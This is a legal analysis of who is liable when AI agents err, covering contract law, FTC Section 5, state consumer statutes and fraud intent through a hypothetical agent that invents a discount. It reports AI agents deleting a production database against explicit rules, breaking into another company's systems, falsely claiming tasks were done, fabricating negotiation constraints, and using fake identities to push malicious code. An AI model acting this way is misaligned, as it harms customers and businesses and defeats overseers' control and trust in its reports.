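Contract law has had rules for automated transactions for more than 25 years, in the federal E-SIGN Act and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. Under UETA, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no human knew about their actions or reviewed the terms. So the woman whose agent bought a lamp while she was asleep is most likely bound by the purchase.

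Under UETA's official comments, an electronic agent is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of the Assistant, but the UETA rule works more clearly against the user, because contract law doesn't require her to have intended each purchase. The drafters also foresaw that such software might one day have "the ability to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and invited courts to read the definition accordingly.

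The two acts are less helpful when an agent gets something wrong. E-SIGN doesn't specify when an agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which one can prove in any manner, but this test almost restates the question of whose act it was.

Under UETA's rule on mistakes, a shopper who types 12 instead of 2 can cancel if the store's program gives her no chance to correct the error, provided that she tells the store promptly, returns the goods and hasn't benefited from them. But the rule only covers errors made by an individual dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If her own agent orders twelve lamps instead of two, the error isn't hers in the rule's sense, and she has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. That law is usually more favorable to her if the store knew or should have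 known that something was wrong. An order for twelve identical desk lamps going to a small apartment might or might not meet that test.

The drafters in 1999 probably assumed that the store would use software and the customer would be a person at a keyboard. A legislature could extend the rule to errors by the customer's agent without changing the rest of the act.

### Less control, less liability

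In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt sees a danger in relying on agency law to decide who pays. An employer's liability for its employees usually doesn't extend to independent contractors, and whether a worker counts as an employee or a contractor depends largely on how much control the employer has. If courts apply the same test to AI agents, a principal might reduce its liability by exercising less control, although an unsupervised agent is probably more dangerous.

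Suppose one water filter company has a manager approve every discount its AI agent offers, while a competitor lets its agent offer any discount without approval. The first company clearly controls its agent, but the second could argue that its agent works more like an outside sales firm. If that argument succeeded, the careless company would have the better defense.

One reply is that the legal test is the right to control, whether or not anybody uses it. The second company can change its agent's instructions or switch it off at any time, so it has more control over the agent than any employer has over a person. This reply answers Kolt in the simple case, but it works less well when a company rents an agent whose settings only the developer can change.

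Treating the agent as a tool avoids the problem more completely. A tool's owner can't claim that the tool is an independent contractor, and under UETA's comments and *Moffatt*, a company doesn't reduce its responsibility by paying less attention. California's AB 316 also bars defendants from pleading that the AI acted autonomously.

Courts can also ask whether the company was careless in deploying the agent, so that a lack of supervision counts against the company. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Wu cites, would hold the people and companies that use AI programs to objective standards of conduct, because the programs have no intentions of their own. But the injured person has to prove what reasonable supervision would have looked like, and a new technology may have no settled practice to use as a standard.

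These replies are fairly convincing for a company that deploys an agent in its own business. Kolt's worry is more serious for developers after *Perplexity*, because the court left open only the possibility that Perplexity's control over the Assistant amounted to access. A cautious developer could move the software that chooses the clicks onto the user's computer. This would distance the developer from Amazon's servers and reduce its risk of liability under the CFAA, but it would also make it harder for the developer to notice or stop an agent that was doing harm.

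A company that doesn't monitor its AI agent learns less about what the agent does, which can help the company avoid liability under statutes that require knowledge or intent.

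## Consumer protection law and the Federal Trade Commission

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone at a company knew what its AI agent was telling customers. Section 5 therefore fits much of what agents do better than most old federal statutes do. Its weaknesses are that only the FTC can enforce it and that refunds are hard to get.

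### Two tests without intent

To prove deception under its 1983 policy statement, the FTC must show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably. It must also show that the point is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they buy or do. It doesn't need to identify a particular customer who was misled, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes. Motive is also irrelevant, a principle that Sayyed (2026) calls well settled in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*.

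This makes sense because the FTC mostly uses Section 5 to order companies to stop. An order to stop a misleading advertisement protects buyers whether the advertiser lied or made an honest mistake.

What the FTC must prove depends on whether a claim is express or implied. If a seller states a price, the FTC can presume that the price is material. If the FTC thinks an advertisement implies a claim that isn't reasonably clear on its face, it needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that consumers understand the advertisement that way.

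Under the test Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The test doesn't depend on whether the company said anything false, and it doesn't mention the company's state of mind. The leading case, from 1984, was about International Harvester tractors that could spray hot fuel at the farmer. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) recounts that the FTC refused to call the company's silence about the danger deceptive, because then almost any omission would be, but did find the silence unfair. An AI agent that harms people without telling them anything false would probably raise the same kind of case.

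### From tractors to hacked hotels

*FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) is the best evidence that Section 5 can cover a new technology without new legislation. In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times, stole card details from more than 619,000 customers and made at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. According to the FTC, Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls. No federal statute specified how hotels had to protect this data, so the FTC sued Wyndham for unfair practices under Section 5.

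Wyndham argued that a business doesn't treat its customers unfairly when criminals attack it. It added that Congress had passed data security laws for particular industries, which would have been unnecessary if the FTC already had power over everyone. It also warned that the FTC would soon be suing supermarkets that were sloppy about sweeping up banana peels. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, rejected these arguments. It replied to the last one that a supermarket where 619,000 customers slipped on banana peels would hardly deserve immunity.

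Wyndham's more serious objection was that it lacked fair notice of what the law required, because the FTC had never issued a rule specifying which security measures a hotel needed. The court agreed that a company is entitled to some notice, but said the amount depends on the court's role. If a court defers to a regulator's reading of a statute, the company should be able to find out what that reading is. But Wyndham had insisted that there was no FTC reading to defer to. The court was therefore interpreting the statute directly, as in any civil case, and Wyndham only needed fair notice that its conduct could fall within the words of the act. Wyndham had that notice, since anyone could weigh the cost of better passwords against the likely harm to customers, and the company had been hacked twice before the third attack. The FTC had also published a security guide for businesses and complaints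 against other companies.

*Loper Bright* probably makes this reasoning more important. Because courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes, companies accused of unfairness should find it harder to demand the stricter kind of notice. For example, a company that gives an AI agent its customers' card numbers without limiting what the agent can charge can't easily argue that it lacked notice because the FTC had no specific rule against doing so.

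The Wyndham court, however, was deciding only whether the FTC's case could go ahead, and the parties settled later in 2015 without Wyndham paying anything. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a reasonable data security program, because the order was too vague to enforce. So the FTC can sue over a careless AI deployment without a new statute, but a court might throw out an order to "supervise your agents reasonably".

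### What the FTC has sued AI companies for

Most of the FTC's AI cases have been about ordinary false advertising. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, reviews several of them:

| Case | What the FTC alleged | Result | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rytr | Its writing tool could produce fake customer reviews | Order in 2024, set aside in 2025 | None |
| Air AI | False promises about earnings, refunds and what its AI could do | Ban on selling business opportunities | $18 million judgment |
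| FBA Machine | False guarantees of income from online shops run with AI software | Ban on selling business opportunities | $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended |
| Workado | Unsupported claims about how well its tool detected AI writing | Ban on false or unsupported claims | None |
| "Active Listening" | Three firms claimed to target ads using overheard conversations | Ban on similar claims | $930,000 in total |

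Air AI sold conversational AI to entrepreneurs and small businesses. The FTC accused it of telling buyers they were likely to earn substantial income, misrepresenting its refund and buyback guarantees, and making unsupported claims about the product's performance. Customers may get back much less than the $18 million judgment. In FBA Machine, for example, the FTC suspended part of the judgment because the defendants couldn't pay.

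The FTC's case against Air AI was about what the company told its own customers, not the conversations its product held. A company that made the same promises to sell useless vending machines would have faced the same charges. The "Active Listening" case had even less to do with AI, because the service consisted of reselling email lists bought from data brokers.

The Rytr case was different because the FTC didn't accuse the company of lying about its product. When subscribers asked Rytr's tool for a customer review, it would add specific details they had never supplied. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr was giving people the means to deceive others, and that mass-producing reviews with no regard for accuracy was unfair. Rytr agreed to stop offering any service for writing reviews.

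Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, dissented, joined by Melissa Holyoak. He argued that the FTC hadn't shown the injury that an unfairness claim requires. He also thought that the supplier of a tool with honest uses is responsible for a user's deception only if it knows, or has reason to know, what the user will do with the tool. Banning the tool because somebody might use it for fraud, he wrote, would threaten "to turn honest innovators into lawbreakers".

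In December 2025 the FTC, under Ferguson, set the order aside. The agency said the complaint hadn't described a violation of Section 5 and the order placed an undue burden on innovation. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* found only one or two other times in the past two decades when the FTC had reopened and set aside a final consent order on its own initiative.

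Ferguson was probably right about the general principle, since people can use a word processor to write fake reviews too. But a feature that generates customer reviews is much closer to fraud than a word processor is. A user who had really bought the product might want help with the wording, but would have less use for invented details about it.

The rule in Ferguson's dissent also puts a knowledge requirement back into Section 5 for developers that supply agents to other companies. The filter company can be liable even if it didn't know that its agent deceived anyone, because the agent was speaking for it. The developer that supplied the agent might escape liability unless it had reason to know about the problem, perhaps because other customers had complained about invented discounts.

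### "What do we do about the tool?"

After OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, people began to talk about "rogue" AI. Ferguson disliked the expression. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, he said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?", according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. He thought companies were describing agents as if they were people in order to avoid blame.

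According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), Ferguson said in an interview that when AI companies had claimed a system had slipped out of human control, audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. He wanted to use the FTC's existing powers, and suggested that its authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches might extend to AI developers. His remarks don't bind the FTC or a court.

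They are more consistent with the Rytr dissent than they may appear to be. Rytr's users decided whether to deceive anyone, whereas a developer that tells its own agent to attack computers in a security test chooses the task. Brinsa reads the two together as a view that responsibility depends on who gave the instructions and what they knew. On the day of the dissent, Ferguson also supported a case against DoNotPay for false claims about what its AI could do.

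But Ferguson's argument is weakest when agents don't follow their instructions, which is also when they cause the most legal trouble. Brinsa describes a coding agent that, in April 2026, took about nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it. It was able to delete the data because it found a password-like token in an unrelated file, and the cloud provider's system let anyone with that token delete the data without confirming.

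Liability under Section 5 doesn't depend on Ferguson's premise, though. Wyndham was potentially liable for making it easy to steal card numbers, even though it hadn't told anyone to steal them. The FTC could similarly argue that it is unfair to give an unreliable agent the power to destroy customers' data. It would have to show that consumers suffered substantial injury, which may be harder when the immediate victim is another technology company.

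Five days after Ferguson's remarks, a senior FTC official said the agency would demand information and testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research group that both companies had used to investigate incidents. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* called it the first official U.S. enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. An investigation doesn't establish that anyone broke the law, but it may still matter because if the FTC sues over an escaped agent, a court will have to decide whether Section 5 covers what an agent does as well as what its maker advertises.

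The FTC can reach this conduct more easily through the public promises AI companies have made about safety, including at the White House on September 29. Zweifel-Keegan points out that the FTC can enforce such promises. If a company says it keeps its agents inside a secure test environment and doesn't, the statement may be deceptive even if nobody can explain why an agent escaped.

### The proposal on altered outputs

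In July 2026 the FTC proposed a broader theory of what AI companies promise. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the ban on deception to companies that market AI systems. Executive Order 14365 had directed the FTC to issue such a statement, and the commissioners approved the proposal 2–0. The comment period closed on July 31, and the statement was still a proposal when DiResta reviewed it on August 19.

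The FTC's proposed policy statement starts from the claim that AI companies have told consumers, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim to give the best output possible. People therefore expect an honest attempt at whatever they asked for. If a company secretly steers the system toward another goal, it may be deceiving them, whatever its reasons. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) explains that a company can avoid this by disclosing the other goal prominently and persistently, but that a sentence buried in the terms of service is not enough. Ordinary mistakes, or hallucinations, aren't violations by themselves, although a company can be liable for misrepresenting how often they happen.

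The FTC worries mainly about ideology, as when a developer trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the developer sees as historical injustices. The agency also suggests that state laws against discrimination by AI, especially Colorado's, might push companies into such distortions, and that federal law would override state laws to the extent that they conflict with it.

A more useful application is to shopping agents, such as the one that overpays for a record player because the agent's maker earns a commission from the shop. The customer never sees a false statement, but she presumably thinks the agent is looking for the best deal for her. Moriarty, who advised a previous FTC chair, lists this among the reasonable expectations that the proposal's reasoning would protect. Section 5 could therefore protect customers in much the same way as a human agent's duty of loyalty,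 without new legislation.

Sayyed likes parts of the proposal but thinks the FTC skipped the hard steps in its own test. The FTC treated slogans from several companies, such as "Meet your thinking partner," as one promise by the whole industry, though most people would see such a slogan as puffery. It also relied on a report that users accept AI answers unchecked more than 90 percent of the time. Sayyed replies that this may show that people rely on AI, but it doesn't show what they believe about how companies train it. The FTC would have an easier time with the record player example, because a survey could ask shoppers whether they expect their agent to take commissions.

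Sayyed also complains that the proposal is one-sided because it treats an undisclosed aim of "equity" as suspect but exempts undisclosed limits for cybersecurity, although both can stop users from getting what they asked for. This objection seems right. If the exemption rests on what consumers expect, the FTC should have some evidence that they expect undisclosed cybersecurity limits but not undisclosed equity aims.

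Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) object to the proposal on free speech grounds in their joint *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026). They argue that developers have no neutral version of a language model to return to, because every stage of training involves choices. They compare the proposal to telling newspapers that, because they have promised readers the truth, they must either change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer that the government finds adequate. They also fear that vague terms would let officials pressure developers without going to court.

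Moriarty's reading partly answers this, because it would let the FTC sue over claims about an AI model but not over opinions the model expresses. A company could build a chatbot with any politics it liked as long as it didn't misrepresent them. But the FTC also presumes that every AI company has implicitly promised neutrality, so a company whose chatbot has a slant would have to publish a disclaimer or risk a lawsuit. That is close to what EFF and its allies feared. Their objection has little force against a case over an invented discount, since they accept that the FTC can pursue specific false statements that cause commercial harm.

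The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, focuses on state law. Its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argue that obeying a state AI law isn't deceptive, and that only Congress can override such laws. Congress has tried and failed to override them, once by a Senate vote of 99 to 1. Sayyed reaches a similar conclusion with a neater argument. If disclosure cures the deception, a company can obey Colorado's law and tell its customers that it does, so the state law doesn't conflict with the federal ban on deception.

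### The discount under Section 5

The water filter agent's promise of 30 percent off was false, a reasonable person would have believed it, and the price was material. So the company probably deceived the woman who ordered the filter, even though nobody at the company knew about the offer. It could have avoided most of the problem by honoring the discount and charging her $280.

The FTC's view that hallucinations aren't violations by themselves wouldn't help the company here, because the proposal is about what people expect from an AI system they are using. As far as the woman knew, she was only buying a filter, and the false statement was about its price. If the developer had promised the filter company, before it bought the agent, that the agent would quote only approved prices, the company might have its own complaint against the developer, much like the small businesses that bought from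 Air AI.

The FTC could also argue that it was unfair to let the agent take orders without checking its offers against a price list. A $120 loss is small, but the injury can be substantial when many people suffer it. If one household in a hundred bought a filter and all of them were promised the discount, the total would be $12,000. The buyers could hardly have avoided the loss during the call, although some might get their money back by disputing the charge. A price check would cost very little. The deception claim is simpler, and the FTC would probably lead with it, but unfairness would be useful if the agent had caused the loss without saying anything, for example by charging a card twice.

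One phone call wouldn't justify an FTC case, though a pattern of invented discounts could. The act allows the agency to proceed only when doing so would be in the public interest, and in 1929 the Supreme Court threw out an FTC case that it saw as essentially a private quarrel between two shops.

### Getting the money back

Even if the FTC won, the woman might not get her $120, because an order to stop offering false discounts wouldn't refund her. For about forty years the FTC avoided this problem by suing under Section 13(b) of the act, which lets it ask a federal court for an injunction. Judges regularly ordered defendants to pay refunds as well.

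The Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). Scott Tucker's companies had made millions of payday loans on misleading terms, and a court had ordered them to pay $1.27 billion. The justices unanimously reversed because Section 13(b) mentions only injunctions. The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19, but it usually has to win an administrative order first. It then has to convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The tests for deception and unfairness have no mental-state requirement, but a version of one therefore applies when the FTC seeks money. A sales manager who had never heard of the discount might have a decent defense.

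If a company breaks one of the FTC's rules, however, Section 19 lets the FTC go straight to court for refunds without proving what anyone knew. The Telemarketing Sales Rule forbids sellers to misrepresent the total cost of what they sell by phone, so the filter company would probably be liable for refunds if its campaign crossed state lines. Like the robocall law, that rule wouldn't apply if the agent had offered the same discount in a chat window on the company's website, and the FTC would have to take the slower route.

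The FTC has continued to recover large sums since it lost the power to obtain refunds under Section 13(b). At a Senate hearing in April 2026, Senator Ted Cruz credited the agency with returning $3.2 billion to consumers in a single year (VanDruff and Cahill, 2026, *FTC Oversight Hearing*). But that money came from cases the FTC chose to bring and could pursue under its remaining powers. A Senate bill, S. 4311, would restore refunds under Section 13(b).

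The FTC's choices also change with its leadership. In early 2026, its consumer protection director said the agency had "no appetite for anything AI-related" in new rules (Holland & Knight, 2026). In April, Ferguson told senators that the FTC shouldn't become the "general all-purpose AI regulator" (Hughes, 2026, *US FTC shouldn't be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*). By the end of September, the FTC was investigating the biggest AI companies, though Congress hadn't changed Section 5 in between. Companies trying to work out their legal risk and consumers hoping for help have to guess what the next chairman will think.

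Policy statements don't make this much more predictable. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a law firm's note, describes them as normally the least binding form of guidance. A court would interpret Section 5 for itself and could ignore the July proposal even if the FTC adopted it. To create a binding rule about AI agents, the FTC would have to use a procedure with advance notice and informal hearings. This would probably take years, and the agents might have changed a good deal by then.

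### State consumer statutes

State law fills part of the gap, because every state has its own statute against deceptive business practices and nearly all of them let consumers sue. Some of these statutes fit the invented discount better than Section 5 does. Texas and California specifically forbid false or misleading statements about the existence or amount of a price reduction. A woman in Texas could sue for her $120 and, if she won, recover her lawyer's fees, without which hardly any lawyer would take the case.

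California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act also gives careful companies a defense. A seller doesn't owe damages if the violation was an unintentional error that happened despite reasonable procedures to prevent it, and if the seller corrects the problem for the customer. Although the Act dates from 1970, it works well for AI agents. A filter company that checked every offer against its price list, and refunded $120 when it missed an error, would have this defense, while a company that never checked and kept the money would not.

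State attorneys general can also sue, without waiting for the FTC. Utah, Texas and Arkansas have sued Snap over My AI, its Snapchat chatbot. Moriarty reports that they accuse the company of describing the chatbot as safe for young users when it would tell them how to hide alcohol and drugs from a parent. The FTC had referred its own complaint against Snap to the Justice Department over a dissent by Ferguson, who thought the complaint misread Section 5 and violated the First Amendment. The complaint isn't public, so he may have had good reasons, but the three states could sue regardless of his view of the law.

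These suits are still about what a company claimed about its AI. A suit over the filter agent's discount would be about what the agent itself said, and differences between state laws matter more in that kind of case. Illinois, for example, requires that the seller intended the buyer to rely on the deception, although the seller needn't have known the statement was false. The woman could argue that a company that uses an agent for its phone calls wants people to rely on whatever the agent tells them. The company could answer that it never meant anyone to rely on an offer it didn't know existed.

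## Fraud law when no human intended the lie

The filter company's Illinois defense, that it never meant anyone to rely on an offer it didn't know existed, would be much stronger against a fraud claim. Unlike deception under Section 5, fraud requires dishonesty, so a prosecutor or plaintiff would have to find it either in what the managers knew before the call or in the agent itself.

### Where fraud requires a mind

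The main federal statute on fraud by phone or internet is the wire fraud law, 18 U.S.C. § 1343. It carries up to 20 years in prison, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mail and Wire Fraud* (2011). The Ninth Circuit's *15.35 Wire Fraud (18 U.S.C. § 1343)*, a model instruction for juries, lists four things the government must prove:

1. The defendant knowingly took part in a scheme to get money or property through false statements or promises.
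2. The statements were material, meaning that they could influence someone to part with money or property.
3. The defendant intended to defraud, which means "to deceive and cheat".
4. The defendant used an interstate phone call or other wire communication to carry out the scheme, or caused someone else to.

The second element, materiality, doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, since a false price is material whoever quotes it. For the fourth, it is enough that the defendant could have foreseen the use of a wire. But the first and third require a person who knew about the scheme and meant to cheat. The Ninth Circuit approved the wording "deceive or cheat" until 2020, but it now requires an intent to "deceive and cheat", which means an intent to take something from the victim as well as to mislead her.

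Civil fraud is mostly judge-made state law. A plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant made a false statement about something material, knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and meant her to rely on it. She also has to show that she reasonably relied on it and lost money. She still has to prove a state of mind, but recklessness is easier to prove than an intent to cheat.

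None of this protects a person who uses an AI agent to commit fraud. Suppose a man tells an agent to phone 5,000 retired people, pretend to be their bank and collect their card numbers. He knows about the scheme and intends to cheat them. He is guilty even though the agent chose the words and he never listened to a call, just as the boss of a crooked call center is guilty without writing the script. Fraud law already covers what he did, though the police may have trouble finding him.

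### The manager orders the discount

In the first version of the water filter case, the sales manager tells the agent to offer 30 percent off to anyone who hesitates, and tells the billing department to charge everyone $400. If any of the calls cross a state line, this is wire fraud.

The manager might argue that the woman lost nothing because the filter is worth $400. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of defense in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025). Using a material lie to get someone to enter a contract that costs her money is enough for fraud, even if the defendant didn't want to leave her worse off overall. The Ninth Circuit also requires the lie to concern the nature of the bargain, and its jury instruction gives price as an example.

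The company would be guilty too. Since a 1909 case involving the New York Central railroad, federal courts have held corporations criminally responsible for crimes employees commit within their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit.

The case would be harder if the manager had only told the agent to say whatever it takes to close a sale. He wouldn't have asked for a lie, but a jury could decide that he wanted one. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) points out that courts ordinarily infer intent from the circumstances. The best evidence would probably be how the manager responded when the first customers complained.

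### The company stops listening

In the second version, the agent invents a discount in about one in twenty test calls. The manager sees this, launches the agent anyway and asks the developer to stop sending him transcripts.

A defendant can't safely say that he didn't know. In *Global-Tech Appliances* (2011), the Supreme Court held that willful blindness can stand in for knowledge. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The company in that case had copied a patented deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. It was a civil patent case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the standard could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

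The manager seems to meet both conditions. One false offer in twenty comes to about 500 over 10,000 calls, so he must have thought it nearly certain that some customers were hearing a false price. He also took a deliberate step when he stopped the transcripts.

That lets the prosecutor show knowledge, but wire fraud also requires an intent to cheat. The billing would be the most important evidence of intent. If the manager expected hundreds of people to hear a lower price and went on charging $400, a jury could well conclude that he meant to keep the difference. If he had arranged refunds for everyone promised a discount, that conclusion would be hard to support. So a prosecution could succeed, though it would be less certain than in the first version.

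The woman's civil claim is stronger because recklessness is enough. Under the Model Penal Code, a widely used template for criminal statutes, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Civil courts use a similar standard, and launching the agent after those test results would almost certainly meet it.

Suppose the manager never tested the agent. Gervais and Nay think failing to stress-test an AI system in a high-risk setting may help prove that a company was aware of the danger. They ran 100 simulated negotiations in which two AI agents bargained over a software license. The agents regularly made up budget limits and cost constraints that weren't in their instructions. Gervais and Nay argue that, as such evidence accumulates, companies will find it harder to claim that an agent's deception surprised them.

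*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) also describes several cases in which an AI agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't. Twenty researchers had spent two weeks trying to break the agents, which had email accounts and control of their own computers.

But a manager can know that AI agents sometimes say false things without believing that his own agent is probably quoting false prices. Human negotiators also often bluff about their budgets, usually without committing fraud. In *Global-Tech*, the Supreme Court said that willful blindness goes beyond recklessness and negligence. A manager who never thought about the problem may have been careless, but he didn't take deliberate steps to avoid learning about it.

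### The careful company

In the third version, the company connects the agent to its price list, makes 2,000 test calls without hearing a false offer, and has an employee check a sample of real calls every week. On the first day, the agent still offers the woman 30 percent off, and the billing system charges her $400.

Here nobody intended the lie, avoided learning about it or ignored a serious risk of it. The prosecutor's only remaining option is to attribute a guilty mind to the company as a whole. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, an appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew. But no employee at the filter company knew anything that would help the prosecutor's case.

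A prosecutor could argue that the company knew whatever its computers had recorded. The price list showed $400 and the call transcript showed an offer of $280, so the company's systems held enough information to show that the offer was false. Even if a court accepted this argument, the prosecutor would have proved only that the company's records contradicted each other, and a criminal charge would almost certainly fail.

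The civil claim probably fails too, but it would have succeeded if a human had made the call. A company is generally liable for fraud when a salesman with apparent authority lies to a customer, even if the company was careful and had forbidden it. But O'Keefe warns that if an AI agent tells the same lie, there may be no wrong to attribute to the company. The woman therefore loses a fraud claim only because the company replaced a person with software, and gaps like this count against relying on existing law.

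Gervais and Nay would close this gap by treating the AI agent's conduct as intentional for some purposes and attributing it to the company. They note that agency law already holds principals liable for misrepresentations an agent makes within its authority. A state court could accept this argument, since judges made the law of civil fraud, but it would first have to decide that software can make a fraudulent statement without a dishonest person behind it.

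In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave AI agents a hacking challenge and left them connected to the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code. Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. A human refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

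American wire fraud law wouldn't cover this unless someone was trying to take money or property. Suppose instead that the agent had tricked the maintainer into sending it money to pay for computing power. There would be a material lie and a loss, but no human intent to defraud, because the testers only wanted to see whether the agent could solve the challenge. Looking for intent in the software wouldn't settle the matter either, because AISI's evidence is mixed on how far the agent treated the exercise as fictional.

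AISI admitted that it hadn't reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as the models improved, which sounds like carelessness at most. Anyone who read the report on the incident and then ran the same test with the same open connection would have a much harder time denying recklessness.

### Whose mind is behind a program

A court in Singapore faced a similar problem in *Quoine v. B2C2*, a contract case. In April 2017 a technical failure at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, left very few offers on its market. A trading program owned by the firm B2C2 defaulted to a preset price of ten bitcoins for one ether, about 250 times the usual rate. Quoine's software accepted that price on behalf of customers whose positions it was closing automatically. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

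Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake. Under Singapore law a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over.

The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) looked at the programmer's state of mind. It asked whether he had written the program knowing, or with reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. The court found that he had not. He had put in the extreme price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he did not foresee the chain of failures that followed. Quoine lost, although one judge dissented and would have asked whether the mistake was obvious to a reasonable person who knew the circumstances.

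Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik criticized this approach before the appeal, arguing in an article on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that a programmer can't know about a future mistake. The court answered that the programmer only needs to have foreseen the type of mistake. That seems a good answer for B2C2's program, which was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* explains that every step in such a program traces back to a decision by the programmer.

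No one decided to invent the discount, and the agent might say something different to the next caller who hesitates. It is also unclear who the programmer is, since it could be the engineers who trained the model, a firm that adapted it for sales calls, or the manager who wrote a page of instructions in English.

*Explainable machine learning*, an article from the British technology law group SCL, suggests that the programmer's knowledge may be the wrong place to look when a system learns its behavior. It quotes the UK Supreme Court's remark that judges can find the governing mind of a company and "will no doubt be able to do the same for robots". But judges may find several possible minds behind a robot, none of which had considered the discount.

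Part of the Singapore test still works. The court said that knowledge counts up to the moment the contract is made, and that it can belong to whoever is running the program. If the filter company learns about the false offers on Tuesday and leaves the agent running on Wednesday to keep the extra money, its knowledge on Wednesday counts, regardless of how the agent came to make the offers. The careful company in the third version would then be much more like the company in the second.

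The Singapore court thought it could adapt existing contract law in small steps and would leave any "more fundamental redesign" to the legislature. The program in that case did exactly what a person had told it to do.

### Judging agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that courts should mostly stop trying to determine what an AI program actually intended. If liability depends on intention, and AI programs have none, they argue, people could escape liability by using AI. They suggest two remedies that the law already uses elsewhere. Courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a statute requires knowledge, recklessness or purpose from a human, courts could instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took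 reasonable care.

Ayres and Balkin base their argument on the reasons for requiring intent. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a prosecution over online threats, the Supreme Court required proof of the speaker's own state of mind, partly because people might otherwise censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program has no liberty to protect and won't censor itself out of fear of a lawsuit. They also think that using an AI agent instead of a human one shouldn't lower anyone's duty of care.

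They apply the idea to defamation and copyright, not fraud. In the water filter case, their two remedies could lead to different results. A court that presumed the agent intended to mislead the woman might hold even the careful company liable, while a court that asked about reasonable care would clear it. The reasonable-care reading fits their proposal better, since fraud requires a particular state of mind. The proposal would then mainly affect a company that never tested its agent or thought about what it might say, because that company would lose the fairly good defense to fraud it has now.

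One problem is that the penalty would fall on the sales manager, who, unlike the software, can be deterred from doing harmless or useful things. Ayres and Balkin could answer that the law already expects reasonable care from drivers and manufacturers. That is persuasive when only money is at stake, but much less so as a reason to imprison someone who should have run more tests. Gervais and Nay want criminal law to cover reckless deployment, but they also warn that stretching the idea of a guilty mind too far would damage the law's credibility.

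Gervais and Nay have a different complaint about Ayres and Balkin, which is that people who insist AI has no intentions underestimate how often the law already invents them, especially for corporations. The criticism seems a little unfair, because one of Ayres and Balkin's two remedies is to presume an intention.

Another objection is that there may be no defendant to hold to a standard of reasonable care. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in a position to bear responsibility. The filter company can be identified because it charged the woman's card, but somebody who released an agent anonymously and left it running might not be.

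The biggest obstacle to the proposal is that courts can't adopt it for every kind of fraud. State judges could change civil fraud, but Congress made intent part of wire fraud, and a federal judge can't replace it with reasonable care, especially when the rule of lenity favors the defendant. A 2023 Senate bill that Ayres and Balkin mention, which never became law, would have similarly changed securities law by replacing the mental-state requirement with strict liability unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

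### Claims that don't depend on intent

The woman in the third version has other claims, and several of them don't require anyone to have been dishonest. The details vary by state, but they look roughly like this:

| Claim | What she must show about the company | What she could get | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
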